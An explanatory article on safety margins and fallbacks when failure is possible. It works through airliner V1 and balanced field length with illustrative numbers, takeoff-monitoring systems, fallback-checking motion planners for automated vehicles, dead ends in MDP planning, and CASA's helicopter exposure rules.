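The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real aircraft. Suppose an airliner accelerates at 2 m/s² on all engines and 1 m/s² after one fails, and brakes at 3 m/s². It lifts off at 75 m/s and needs another 300 m to reach 35 ft. To keep the sums short, suppose also that the engine fails exactly at V1, and leave out the 115% test. With V1 written as *V*, in metres per second:

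stop distance = *V*²/4 + *V*²/6 + 2*V*

go distance = *V*²/4 + (75² − *V*²)/2 + 300

The distances needed to stop and to continue both include *V*²/4, which the aircraft covers while accelerating to V1. To stop, it needs another *V*²/6 for braking and 2*V* for the two-second allowance. To continue, it has to accelerate from V1 to 75 m/s on the remaining power and then climb.

A higher V1 lengthens the stop because the aircraft has more speed to lose, but it shortens the continued takeoff because the aircraft does more of its accelerating on full power. At a V1 of about 66.8 m/s, both distances are about 1,995 m. Engineers call this distance the *balanced field length*, and it is generally the shortest runway the aircraft can use at that weight.

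| Runway | Can stop from up to | Can continue from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 m | 65.2 m/s | 69.6 m/s | gap of about 4.5 m/s |
| 1,995 m | 66.8 m/s | 66.8 m/s | the sets meet |
| 2,200 m | 70.3 m/s | 60.4 m/s | overlap of 9.9 m/s |

On the 2,200 m runway, the planner can choose any V1 from 60.4 to 70.3 m/s. On the 1,900 m runway, no V1 works, because for about 2.2 seconds the aircraft is moving too fast to stop on the runway and too slowly to continue the takeoff if an engine fails.

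Recognition time lengthens both distances. If the engine fails one second before V1, at 65.8 m/s, the aircraft gains the last 1 m/s at half the usual rate. This adds about 33 m to both the stop and the continued takeoff, so the balanced V1 stays the same but the runway has to be longer by that amount.

The example also shows why a pilot cannot use the two-second allowance as thinking time. Suppose the engine fails at V1 on the 1,995 m runway and the pilot waits two seconds before braking. The aircraft keeps accelerating during the wait, so it stops about 47 m beyond the end, even with perfect braking. The 1978 rule would have covered that wait. If the pilot waits one more second, the aircraft leaves the runway at about 29 m/s (104 km/h) and stops 140 m beyond the end.

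### Removing the gap

Aviation rules prohibit takeoffs where this gap exists. eCFR's *§ 121.189 Airplanes* bars an American airline from taking off at a weight for which the accelerate-stop distance exceeds the length of the runway plus any stopway, an area beyond the end that can support a braking aircraft. The takeoff distance also may not exceed the length of the runway plus any clearway, an obstacle-free area that the aircraft can climb over. The clearway counts only up to half the length of the runway, and the takeoff run must fit on the runway itself.

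As the FAA points out, an operator cannot lengthen the runway, and the route largely determines the fuel, so the usual remedy is to leave passengers or cargo behind. A lighter aircraft accelerates faster and lifts off at a lower speed. In the example, if thrust, braking rate and climb distance stay the same, cutting the weight by about 3%, or about 2 tonnes for a 70-tonne airliner, is enough to make the two sets meet on the 1,900 m runway. At the original weight, a stopway of about 260 m would also make them meet.

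Without these measures, a pilot whose engine failed in the gap might still avoid a crash by either stopping or continuing. If the engine failed at 67 m/s on the 1,900 m runway, a pilot who braked instantly and perfectly would stop after about 1,870 m. A pilot who continued would lift off after about 1,690 m and cross the end of the runway below 35 ft. The rules count neither option as a fallback, because each uses up the margin meant for slow reactions, weak brakes or obstacles.

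### Choosing V1 within the range

When the runway is longer than the balanced field length, the choice of V1 divides the spare distance between stopping and continuing. On the 2,200 m runway in the example, the extremes look like this:

| V1 | Runway left after stopping | Runway left on reaching 35 ft |
|---|---|---|
| 60.4 m/s | 558 m | none |
| 66.8 m/s | 205 m | 205 m |
| 70.3 m/s | none | 323 m |

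The main argument for a low V1 is that stopping from high speed is dangerous. The energy the brakes must absorb is proportional to the square of the speed, so a stop from 60.4 m/s puts about 26% less energy into them than one from 70.3 m/s. *Rejected Takeoff*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, says it is universally recognised that the risk of stopping grows as the aircraft nears V1. With a low V1, the crew are meant to continue in cases where they might otherwise attempt a fast stop with little runway ahead.

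A high V1 helps a crew that continues the takeoff after an engine failure, because the aircraft is faster when the engine fails and reaches 35 ft sooner, which matters if there are obstacles beyond the runway. A higher V1 also leaves less time between V1 and liftoff, when the crew expects to continue but may discover that the aircraft will not fly. In the example, with all engines running, that time is about 7.3 seconds for a V1 of 60.4 m/s and 2.3 seconds for a V1 of 70.3 m/s.

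Choosing a lower V1 leaves the stop set unchanged. With V1 at 60.4 m/s, the aircraft could still stop on the 2,200 m runway from 70 m/s, but its crew has agreed not to try after an ordinary engine failure. The speed is fixed in advance so they don't have to judge the remaining runway in the few seconds available. Lacagnina describes the balanced value as typical practice, which makes sense when there is no particular reason to favour stopping or continuing.

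### Wet runways

Water reduces braking but has little effect on the engines, so the stop set shrinks while the go set stays much the same. The FAA originally proposed to treat wet braking force as half the dry value. The rule in section 25.109 instead calculates friction from tyre pressure and ground speed, then multiplies it by the efficiency of the anti-skid system. Without a tested figure, that efficiency is 0.3 for a simple on-off system and 0.8 for a fully modulating one. Manufacturers may assume better braking on grooved or porous runways and may count reverse thrust.

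The 1998 rule also lowered the height an aircraft must reach by the end of a wet runway after an engine failure, from 35 ft to 15 ft. The aircraft can therefore continue the takeoff after an engine failure at a lower speed, which allows a lower V1. This reduces the number of stops from high speed on a slippery surface, but an aircraft that continues may cross the runway end at a lower height. The FAA considered this acceptable because some dry-runway takeoffs with a clearway already crossed the runway end at 13 to 17 ft, and Britain had used the 15 ft figure for years without reported problems. The FAA did not let operators using the lower height also take credit for a clearway, since the aircraft might then lift off almost at the end of the runway.

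In the example, suppose that rain cuts the braking rate to 2 m/s² and that the aircraft reaches 15 ft 200 m after liftoff. On the 1,995 m runway, where the two sets met when it was dry, the crew can stop only from 61.2 m/s or less. They can continue only from 66.8 m/s or more under the 35 ft standard, or from 63.8 m/s or more under the 15 ft standard. The lower height removes more than half of the gap, and the operator has to remove the rest by reducing weight.

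### What the calculation leaves out

V1 protects the crew against the failure of one engine in an aircraft that otherwise matches the data used to calculate it. If both engines of a twin fail after V1, the crew cannot continue the takeoff and may no longer have room to stop. The crew is then in an avoid region, even though V1 was calculated correctly.

Some problems appear only at rotation speed, when the pilot tries to lift the nose. In large aircraft this speed is often well above V1, and SKYbrary attributes many of the most serious overruns after rejected takeoffs to aircraft that would not rotate on a runway with no length to spare. Aircraft commonly fail to rotate because their weight or centre of gravity differs from what the crew believes. In the example, if the pilot pulls back at 72 m/s on the 1,995 m runway and the nose does not rise, the aircraft needs a total of 2,160 m to stop,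 even if braking starts instantly. The crew has to stop anyway and accept an overrun.

A burst tyre removes the braking force of its wheel, so the aircraft needs more than the calculated distance to stop. Airbus therefore recommends continuing the takeoff after a single tyre failure above V1 minus 20 knots, provided there is no sign of other damage. In 1998 the FAA also left out the runway that an aircraft uses while lining up for takeoff, although European operating rules adopted in 1995 required airlines to allow for it.

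Wrong entries are harder to notice because the crew still has a normal-looking V1. On 3 March 2021, both pilots of a Boeing 737 at Lisbon calculated their takeoff for the full runway but started from an intersection partway along it. According to SKYbrary, the aircraft only just lifted off before the end of the runway and would probably have overrun if the crew had rejected the takeoff at high speed.

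An error in weight or thrust can remove both fallbacks. Suppose the example aircraft's thrust is set too low, so it accelerates 15% more slowly than planned, both before and after an engine failure. If an engine fails at the planned V1 of 66.8 m/s, the aircraft needs about 2,190 m to stop or 2,290 m to continue the takeoff, but the runway is only 1,995 m long.

EASA's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025) analyses 118 investigated events worldwide between 1998 and 2023 in which crews used wrong takeoff data or started from the wrong place. Eighteen were accidents, and five of them killed a total of 283 people. In 14 cases, someone had entered the aircraft's weight without fuel as the takeoff weight. In a 2015 incident at Paris, the crew of a Boeing 777 freighter used a weight that was wrong by 100 tonnes. These numbers do not give an error rate, because they include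 only investigated events.

### Detecting poor acceleration before V1

An onboard system can catch many of these errors before the engines reach takeoff power by checking whether the weight, speeds and runway are consistent. During the takeoff roll, it can also compare the aircraft's actual acceleration with what the crew planned, which can catch a wrong weight that looked plausible beforehand.

Airbus has had such a system, called Takeoff Monitoring, in service since 2018, and developed it first for the A380. From 30 knots, it compares actual with expected acceleration. If the shortfall exceeds 15% when the aircraft reaches 90 knots, it shows the crew a red warning. EASA reports that by the end of 2024 every A380 and A350 had the function, and Airbus was developing it for the A320 and studying it for the A330.

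An early warning, at 90 knots (46.3 m/s), leaves plenty of room to stop. An aircraft accelerating at 1.7 m/s², about 15% below plan in the example, reaches that speed after about 630 m, 12 seconds before V1. It can then stop within about 1,080 m of its starting point, including the two-second allowance.

A 14% shortfall would not trigger the warning, yet in the example it would lengthen the stop from V1 by about 180 m. A tighter threshold, however, could cause more unnecessary alerts. Ordinary errors in the recorded weight of A350s shift the takeoff distance by about 10% either way, according to an Airbus analysis in the October 2025 minutes from RTCA (2026), an American aviation standards body. About 30% of takeoffs have no runway to spare. If a system compared the engine-failure distance with the runway with no margin, half of these takeoffs, or 15% of the total, might produce an unnecessary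 alert.

A false alert can prompt an unnecessary stop at high speed. EASA's *Proposed amendment to CS-25* (2025) therefore classes a false alert as potentially more serious than the loss of the system. Under the proposal, the system would warn at a speed "sufficiently below V1" for a safe stop, designers could suppress alerts after V1, and the crew would keep the final decision.

EASA estimates that the proposed checks could have prevented 105 of its 118 events. Checks of the entered data and the aircraft's position could have prevented 93 of these. Monitoring during the takeoff roll could have caught 50 events, but only 12 that the other checks would have missed. Most of the benefit therefore comes from finding the mistake before the aircraft starts to roll. Preventing another eight events would have required sensors that measure the aircraft's weight and balance.

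Manufacturers have chosen different ways to track the takeoff roll. Minutes from RTCA (2024) describe an Embraer design that monitors acceleration continuously from 20 knots to V1, and a Gulfstream design that also uses measured acceleration. EASA reported in 2025 that Boeing was developing a system too, and that Honeywell had not yet applied to certify its own. *Brazil Certifies Embraer’s Auto Takeoff System for E195-E2* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Brazil has since approved an Embraer system that automates the E195-E2's takeoff. According to *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA's proposed requirements for that system cover automated rotation and takeoff performance. Automating rotation is a separate task from warning of poor acceleration.

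The choice of V1 complicates the design of a distance-based alert. RTCA's *Takeoff Performance Monitoring System Strategy* (2026), the minutes of a January 2026 meeting with its European counterpart EUROCAE, records a warning from Gulfstream about this. After an engine failure, an aircraft with the lowest permitted V1 may lift off farther along the runway than the point where an aircraft with the highest V1 reaches 35 ft. In the worked example on the 2,200 m runway, the aircraft lifts off at 1,900 m with V1 at 60.4 m/s, but is already at 35 ft by 1,877 m with V1 at 70.3 m/s. A designer who ignores V1 when setting the alert distance could therefore treat an acceptable takeoff as a failing one.

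Participants at the same meeting also discussed an aircraft that accelerates so slowly that it may never reach the speed at which the system would check it. They did not agree whether the standard should require an alert in this case.

Regulation still lags the technology. EASA's 2025 proposal would require monitoring during the takeoff roll on new designs of 35 tonnes or more that carry cargo or more than 19 passengers, leaving business jets and regional turboprops largely exempt. EASA expected to adopt the rule for new designs in mid-2026 and extend it to newly built aircraft of existing designs from early 2033, but did not propose to require the system on aircraft already in service. In January 2026 RTCA noted that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal, and moved the expected publication of the technical standard to June 2027. EUROCAE's *Take-off Performance Awareness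 and Alerting System (TOPAAS)* page gives 31 March 2027 as the target for its version. The British regulator expected its own rules to take about five years and had not decided whether to make the systems compulsory.

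## Computing the region for automated vehicles and planners

An automated car's software has to compute its avoid region while driving, often several times a second, because the region changes whenever a cyclist turns or a lorry blocks the view. By contrast, a helicopter manufacturer measures the height-velocity diagram once, and an airline works out V1 before each takeoff.

The software rarely maps the whole region. It usually checks one *plan segment* at a time, the part of the plan it will run before checking again, to see whether a fallback would still exist when the segment ends. This test draws on three related ideas from robotics and control theory.

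### Inevitable collisions, viability and backward reachability

Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, define an *inevitable collision state* as one from which a robot will eventually hit something whatever it does next. Let *u* stand for a complete choice of future controls, such as steering and braking, and let *x*(*t*) be the state that these controls produce at time *t*, starting from *x*. Then:

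inevitable collision states = {*x* : for every *u*, *x*(*t*) is a collision at some *t* ≥ 0}

If a car cannot steer around an obstacle ahead, a collision is inevitable once the car is closer than *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed and *a* is its braking deceleration. With braking of 6 m/s², that distance is 0.19 m at 1.5 m/s, 18.75 m at 15 m/s and 75 m at 30 m/s. LaValle's textbook describes the same effect in *The region of inevitable collision*, where the region is barely larger than the obstacle at low speeds but grows dramatically as speed rises.

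Harm is not yet inevitable in an avoid region. A car nearing the top of a hill at 15 m/s is in an avoid region for a hidden hazard, such as a broken-down car just out of sight, if it could not stop in time. This is true even if the road beyond is clear and no harm will follow.

The *viability kernel* describes the boundary from the safe side. If *S* is the set of acceptable states, then:

viability kernel = {*x* : for some *u*, *x*(*t*) stays in *S* for all *t* ≥ 0}

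When *S* contains every collision-free state and everything around the robot moves predictably, each state is either in the kernel or an inevitable collision state. The kernel is more general because *S* can also exclude other harms, such as leaving the road.

Other road users are unpredictable, so a planner that must guarantee safety has to find controls that work for every movement they might make. In some states the car has no such controls but may still escape if the others move out of its way. The planner has to treat those states as unsafe.

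*Backward reachability* starts from where a fallback should end. This is the *terminal safe set*, *C*, the states in which the system can remain safely for as long as needed. The calculation then works back to the states that can reach *C* within a time *T*:

backward reachable set = {*x* : for some *u*, *x*(*t*) stays in *S* up to time *T*, and *x*(*T*) is in *C*}

Every state in this set is also in the viability kernel, because the system can go to *C* and stay there, but the kernel can contain states outside this set. For example, if *C* means standing still in front of the obstacle and *T* is 2 seconds, a car braking at 6 m/s² can lose only 12 m/s in that time. A car doing 15 m/s is therefore outside the set however far away the obstacle is, and *T* has to be at least 2.5 seconds to include it.

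Engineers can also work backwards from collisions. In *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) enlarge obstacles in a space that includes the robot's motion as well as its position. Their algorithm is for stationary surroundings.

Computing the exact kernel is seldom practical. In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) call this computation generally intractable. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* approximates the kernel for a robot among moving obstacles and concludes that ensuring safety forever is impossible in general, although its method does so in two special cases.

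An approach that takes less computation is to choose one backup manoeuvre, such as braking hard in the lane, and work out the states from which it would keep the vehicle safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call these states the manoeuvre's recoverable set. A better driver might escape from states outside the set, but a computer can test whether a state belongs to it in milliseconds by simulating a single manoeuvre.

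### The rule for running a segment

Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, let a car carry out an intended movement only after software has verified it as safe. If the intended movement would lead to a dangerous situation, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory instead. Planners of this kind repeat four steps:

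1. Propose the next segment towards the goal.
2. Compute a fallback from the end of that segment into the terminal safe set.
3. Check the segment and the fallback together against every movement that other road users might make.
4. If they pass, run the segment and keep the new fallback. If not, carry out the fallback already held.

Checking the segment alone is not enough. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), a paper on air traffic over cities, points out that an ordinary planner's trajectory may end in a state from which the vehicle cannot recover.

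Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle that blocks the road. It plans in half-second segments and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 18.75 m to stop. It already has one fallback, which is to brake immediately.

| Proposed segment | Distance left at its end | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-second at 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 18.75 m | run it |
| Second half-second at 15 m/s | 15 m | 18.75 m | brake instead |

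The car brakes after the first segment and stops 3.75 m short of the obstacle. The car would not have hit anything during the second segment either, so a planner that checked only for collisions within each segment would have run it. The car would then have hit the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h), even with perfect braking.

A planner can also choose an option between full speed and an emergency stop. For the second half-second, it could propose slowing at 3 m/s². The car would end that segment at 13.5 m/s with about 15.4 m left and would need about 15.2 m to stop, so the rule allows the proposal.

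Shorter segments bring the car closer to the true boundary. With quarter-second segments, the car could drive three at full speed and begin braking exactly 18.75 m from the obstacle. That would leave no margin for error, whereas the unused 3.75 m in the original plan provides some.

The choice of fallback also moves the boundary. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, tested their planner with fail-safe braking of 4 m/s², a compromise between stopping comfortably and stopping less often. At that rate the example car needs 28.1 m to stop, so the planner would reject even the first segment.

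### Why the rule keeps a fallback available

The proof is by induction. The car starts with a verified fallback. Suppose it has one at the start of a given segment. If that segment passes the check, the car drives it and ends with the new fallback that the planner computed for that point. If the segment fails, the car follows the fallback it already has, and the rest of that manoeuvre remains available at the next decision. Either way, the car has a fallback at the next decision, and therefore at every decision in the journey.

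The car can abandon a fallback after starting it. If the obstacle moves away while the car is braking, the planner can find a new segment that passes, and the car can speed up again.

Agrawal and Panagou prove that software can guarantee lasting safety by checking only until the vehicle reaches the terminal safe set, because a known controller can then keep it there. Pek and Althoff define such regions for road traffic, calling them invariably safe sets, and compute slightly smaller versions quickly enough to use while driving. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

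A car that stops in a live motorway lane may not be able to stay there safely, so stopping is not always enough. Passive motion safety, a weaker standard in robotics, requires only that the robot be at rest if a collision becomes unavoidable.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) states two assumptions behind the induction. The vehicle must start in a state with a safe fallback. The software must also calculate exactly where other road users could go, or overestimate it, because an underestimate can leave the vehicle with a fallback that does not work. Overestimating makes the vehicle stop more often than necessary.

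If an overestimate covered everything other road users could do, the car could never drive, so Nyberg and colleagues assume that others obey traffic rules. Pek's thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), calls its guarantee "legal safety". A guarantee that assumes lawful behavior does not cover a driver who runs a red light into the car's path.

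The proof also depends on the car's braking and sensing. If the road is wet and the example car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28.1 m to stop after the first segment but has only 22.5 m, so it hits the obstacle. The sensors must also detect everything in view. Nyberg and colleagues assume they do, but suggest that future planners could relax this assumption by treating the edge of the visible area as hidden. A braking fallback doesn't help if the named failure is a brake failure.

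Computing time matters too. At the end of its first segment, the example car has 3.75 m to spare, which it covers in a quarter of a second. If the planner is still working after that, the fallback is no longer available. The safe design is to start the fallback automatically unless a new plan has passed its check in time.

### Choosing when to switch

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou built this default into a method named *gatekeeper*, which sits between a vehicle's planner and its controls. It joins the first part of the planner's proposed trajectory to a backup manoeuvre and checks the combined trajectory. If the combined trajectory passes, the vehicle commits to it, including the time of the switch to the backup. If no later one passes, the vehicle follows the last trajectory it committed to and switches to the backup at the scheduled time.

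Gatekeeper mainly decides when the vehicle would switch. It tests several switching times and, in its original form, chooses the latest one that passes. An older method, model predictive shielding, tests only the end of the next short update. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more.

Their simulations show how much this can matter. In one, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway with a safe pocket at the side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. Kim and colleagues compared gatekeeper with model predictive shielding and a backup control barrier function, which continuously adjusts the robot's controls to keep it within the recoverable set.

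| Method | Time following the original plan in the hallway | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes |

The obstacle never hit the robot in the hallway under any method, but the first two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket. Gatekeeper made the robot wait for the obstacle to pass once, then let it go. The goal was also a terminal safe set, so gatekeeper could use reaching it as a fallback, and in effect searched for the go set as well as the stop set.

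If the planner looks further ahead, the robot may reach a point on the way to the goal where it can no longer get back to the pocket in time. Its safety then depends on predictions of the obstacle's motion over several seconds. If the obstacle moves faster than the model allows, the robot can no longer rely on reaching the goal as its fallback.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a car on a five-lane highway whose backup manoeuvre was to move to an empty lane. The two other methods made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear, because their decisions depended mainly on whether the backup would work soon. Gatekeeper never changed the original plan. The averages for both tests come from only five runs each, and Kim and colleagues warn that gatekeeper loses much of its advantage if it does not search far enough ahead.

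Agrawal and Panagou tested gatekeeper on simulated aircraft flying in formation past 24 zones they had to avoid. The backup was to join the leader's path, which the planner had already found to be safe. Gatekeeper kept every aircraft out of the zones, while a barrier-function method and a standard trajectory optimiser both let aircraft enter them. Gatekeeper took 3.61 seconds to compute, after about 13 seconds spent finding the leader's path, while the optimiser took 302.65 seconds. The test did not cover collisions between the aircraft.

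### Planning for what the car cannot see

Hidden road users create avoid regions that a driver may not notice. Nyberg and colleagues cite three collisions in which something blocked a driverless Waymo car's view. In San Francisco in February 2024, for example, a car struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck.

Their planner makes two predictions for every segment. It considers only segments that leave a fallback if someone emerges from a hidden area. Among those, it chooses the one that performs best if nobody emerges and visible traffic behaves as expected. It also accounts for what the car will be able to see later, so the car can slow down before the view gets worse.

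In a simulation, a car drove over a crest on a single-lane road. It started at 14 m/s and aimed for 15 m/s, could brake at up to 5 m/s², and updated its plan every 0.2 seconds. As it approached the crest, the distance it could see fell from 50 m to 15 m. If the car needs one update before it starts to brake, it can stop within 15 m only from about 11.3 m/s or less. At 15 m/s it would need 25.5 m.

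They ran three versions of the planner, each with a clear road and with a stationary car hidden beyond the crest. The first ignored hidden traffic, kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time when the stationary car appeared. The second used the same planner but added a safety check that could override it. The check changed nothing for the first two seconds, then made the car brake hard, even when the road was clear. The car then accelerated sharply until the check intervened again.

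The third version, the new planner, slowed the car smoothly ahead of the crest, stopped in time for the hidden car and never needed the emergency override. Both the second and third versions kept a fallback throughout, so they differed in how they drove. The test was simple, with perfect sensors and no steering.

### When no route satisfies the rule

When every segment towards the goal fails the check, the planner stays where it is, perhaps forever, unless someone relaxes the rule. Before doing that, a designer should find out whether a safe route exists. In the hallway test, two methods waited indefinitely even though the third found a way through. A better backup manoeuvre, a longer search or another sensor may be enough.

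In other cases the gap is real, as when Müller and Buchholz's merging car has to cross a stretch with no fail-safe trajectory to join the main road. Robots face a similar problem in crowds. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, found that so many states there count as inevitable collisions that a robot has to stop and wait too often. They replaced the yes-or-no test with an estimate of the collision probability, so that the robot could move whenever this was low enough.

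A bound of this kind is the simplest way to relax the strict test. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) combines the two. The software first uses a backward reachable set to clear the situations that are safe under any permitted behaviour. It then estimates a collision probability only for the rest, and flags those above 5%.

A bound on the chance of failure in each segment allows a higher chance of failure over the whole route. If a planner accepted a 5% chance of failure on each of ten segments, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40%. Frequent replanning can reduce the risk, because the car learns what other road users are doing and can change course. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020), which uses probability limits instead of strictly avoiding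 inevitable collisions, cites earlier work for this remedy. Replanning helps much less once the car has entered a stretch where it can neither stop nor turn away.

### Dead ends and the price of failure

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) treats the problem as planning under uncertainty. It uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which every action has a cost and leads to each possible next state with a known probability. MDPs suit both the movements of robots and plans made of separate steps, including those of AI agents that use software tools.

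A *dead end* is a state from which the goal is out of reach whatever the agent does. To find dead ends, the planner calculates *P*(*s*), the best possible chance of reaching the goal from each state *s*. It is 1 at the goal, and everywhere else:

*P*(*s*) = the highest value, over all actions, of Σ (probability of moving to *s*′) × *P*(*s*′)

The dead ends are the states where *P*(*s*) = 0. If an agent can wait in one state forever, any value of *P* satisfies the equation for waiting there, so the software may wrongly give waiting a positive probability of reaching the goal. Kolobov and colleagues use an algorithm that finds and removes such loops.

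If at least one plan is certain to reach the goal from the starting state, the dead ends are avoidable. The planner can treat their cost as infinite and look for the lowest-cost plan that never enters one. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) adds the "attention state", a state from which at least one way of acting has no chance of reaching the goal. An agent in such a state may still reach the goal by acting differently.

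Kolobov and colleagues offer two ways to choose a plan when every plan might reach a dead end. The first assigns a finite penalty to failure and minimises the total expected cost. In their example, a traveller with an expensive concert ticket remembers the concert only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, but a regular flight with a connection is much cheaper. Since missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, the traveller should take the regular flight.

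A finite penalty for dead ends can hide a large risk. In another of their examples, one action costs 1 and has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, while a second costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty of 4, the first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second, so a planner that compares only expected costs would rank them equally.

The second way is for failures to which nobody would assign a finite penalty, such as deaths on an Everest expedition. The planner first finds the plans with the highest chance of reaching the goal, then picks the one with the lowest cost. Kolobov and colleagues prove that a high enough finite penalty gives the same answer. They know of no principled way to choose that penalty in advance, but a value of 500 worked on all the benchmark problems they tried. Solving those problems with the penalty was at least ten times faster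 than using the two-step method.

An invented example shows how the relaxations differ. A robot can take route A, which has a cost of 10 and a 2% chance of unrecoverable failure, or route B, which has a cost of 60 and a 1% chance. The last column adds a third option, abandoning the task and staying safely in place, at a cost of 100.

| Rule | Must choose a route | Can stay put for 100 |
|---|---|---|
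| Always keep a fallback | neither allowed | stay |
| Cheapest with failure risk up to 5% | A | A |
| Cheapest with failure risk up to 1.5% | B | B |
| Cheapest with failure risk up to 0.5% | neither allowed | stay |
| Penalty of 1,000 for failure | A (30 against 70) | A |
| Penalty of 10,000 for failure | B (160 against 210) | stay |
| Highest chance of reaching the goal | B | B |

Under a bound, differences in risk below the limit don't affect the choice, so at a limit of 5% the robot takes A even though B is half as likely to end in failure. If the planner uses a penalty instead, the robot weighs every reduction in risk against what it must give up, but it may accept a high risk if the penalty for failure is too low. Someone has to choose the limit or the penalty, as aviation authorities do when they set numerical targets for acceptable risk.

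The last row shows a danger in maximising the chance of success. A robot that stays put never reaches the goal, so this rule ranks staying safe no higher than crashing. It would choose B even if B failed 99% of the time, provided A was worse. The finite-penalty model has a related problem because it penalises giving up as much as hitting a dead end. If stopping safely is acceptable, the designer has to include it as a separate outcome with a lower penalty.

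## Reducing the time spent without a fallback

When a route crosses an avoid region, the best remedy is to remove the region. If the region has to stay, the planner can look for a path that spends less time in it, or for a way to help the people involved survive the failure for longer. Checking the equipment just before commitment also helps, but only by making the failure less likely.

Helicopter operators have worked on this in unusual detail, counting exposure in seconds. *Performance Class 2 with exposure operations* (2025), guidance from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, covers multi-engine helicopters that take off or land where losing one engine may leave the crew with no safe way down or away. CASA approves each operator for a maximum exposure time of between 9 and 36 seconds, depending on the engines' failure rate, and allows exposure only within 300 ft of the height of the landing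 site.

### Where exposure starts and finishes

CASA considers two safe outcomes if an engine fails on approach to a pad with no safe landing ground around it. The helicopter may have enough speed or height to fly away on the remaining engine, or the pilot may be able to bring it to a safe stop on the pad. The crew is exposed only if neither is possible.

A helicopter crew is exposed during takeoff when the aircraft is inside the avoid region of its height-velocity diagram, as in a vertical climb out of a football field, or when the ground below is unfit for a forced landing.

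CASA's tables show where the exposure starts and ends in each case. These points depend on whether the helicopter is within its Category A limits, the weights and procedures for which the flight manual shows that the pilot can land or fly away after an engine failure. In the condensed versions below, a "safe climb" means that the helicopter has reached its takeoff safety speed, at which it can climb on one engine, and will stay 35 ft clear of obstacles.

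| Takeoff | Exposure starts | Exposure finishes |
|---|---|---|
| *Within Category A limits* | | |
| Open ground unfit for a forced landing | when no room remains to stop | at the decision point or the safe climb, whichever is later |
| Confined pad, pilot climbs on past a fixed decision point | at the decision point | when high enough to drop, gain speed and clear the obstacles |
| Confined pad, pilot moves forward at a fixed decision point | at the decision point | at the safe climb |
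| Confined pad, pilot can raise the decision point far enough | no exposure | |
| Raised deck, too little height below it | at the decision point | at the safe climb |
| Raised deck, enough height below it | no exposure if the procedure also avoids the deck edge | |
| *Above Category A limits* | | |
| Confined pad or raised deck | on entering the avoid region | at the safe climb |

Landings differ because a pilot who can no longer fly away may still be able to reach the pad.

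| Landing | Exposure starts | Exposure finishes |
|---|---|---|
| *Within Category A limits* | | |
| Raised deck, too little height below it | at the last point from which the pilot can fly away | at the landing decision point |
| Other sites, with the right procedure | no exposure | |
| *Above Category A limits* | | |
| Confined pad, steep or two-stage approach | at the last point from which the pilot can fly away | at the pad |
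| Ground-level pad, normal approach at a constant angle | no exposure | |
| Raised deck, approach to a point beside it | at the last point from which the pilot can fly away | over the deck |

### Removing the region

Carrying less weight can remove the exposure, just as leaving cargo behind can ensure that an airliner is always able to either stop or continue its takeoff. A helicopter too heavy for its Category A limits enters the avoid region soon after leaving a confined pad, often at 15 to 20 ft, and stays exposed until it reaches a safe climb. If the helicopter is light enough and has room to follow the Category A procedure, the pilot can always land or fly away if an engine fails.

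Even a helicopter that is light enough may be unable to follow the procedure because of its surroundings. For example, trees ahead may require a decision point higher than the flight manual allows. The pilot can climb past the published point, but an engine failure might then drop the helicopter back onto the pad hard enough to break it. Or the pilot can move forward at the published point and risk hitting the trees after an engine failure. CASA wants the operator to choose by considering who would get hurt in each case and how long each exposure lasts.

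CASA recommends limiting the helicopter's weight over populated areas so that it can climb at an 8% gradient on one engine, which is 324 ft per minute at 40 knots. The lower weight may not remove the exposure, but it gives the pilot more power to steer away from people if an engine fails.

After an engine failure at a raised deck, the pilot can let the helicopter sink past the edge and use the drop, instead of a longer runway, to gain speed. In CASA's landing example, the flight manual gives a height loss of 85 ft. With 35 ft of clearance added, the helicopter must be at least 120 ft above any obstacle on the surface for the pilot to abandon the landing safely.

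A landing decision point 130 ft above the sea leaves 10 ft to spare, which is not enough to clear a supply boat standing 20 ft out of the water. Tides, waves and the loading of a floating vessel also change the height available, so CASA tells operators to allow for them. A faster helicopter would lose much less height, but pilots cannot work out how much less from the manual.

Spare engine power helps too. CASA's rule of thumb is to fly the approach so that the two engines together never have to produce more than one engine's takeoff power until the helicopter is over the pad. If one engine fails before that point, the other can carry the helicopter to the pad, perhaps for a hard but safe landing.

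The operator can also choose a different site. CASA's approval covers an operator and a type of helicopter, not specific sites, and the operator has to judge whether the exposure is acceptable at each site. A heliport in open country may be acceptable when one surrounded by apartment blocks is not, even if the engine is equally likely to fail at both. CASA asks operators to identify in advance the sites where they will not accept exposure.

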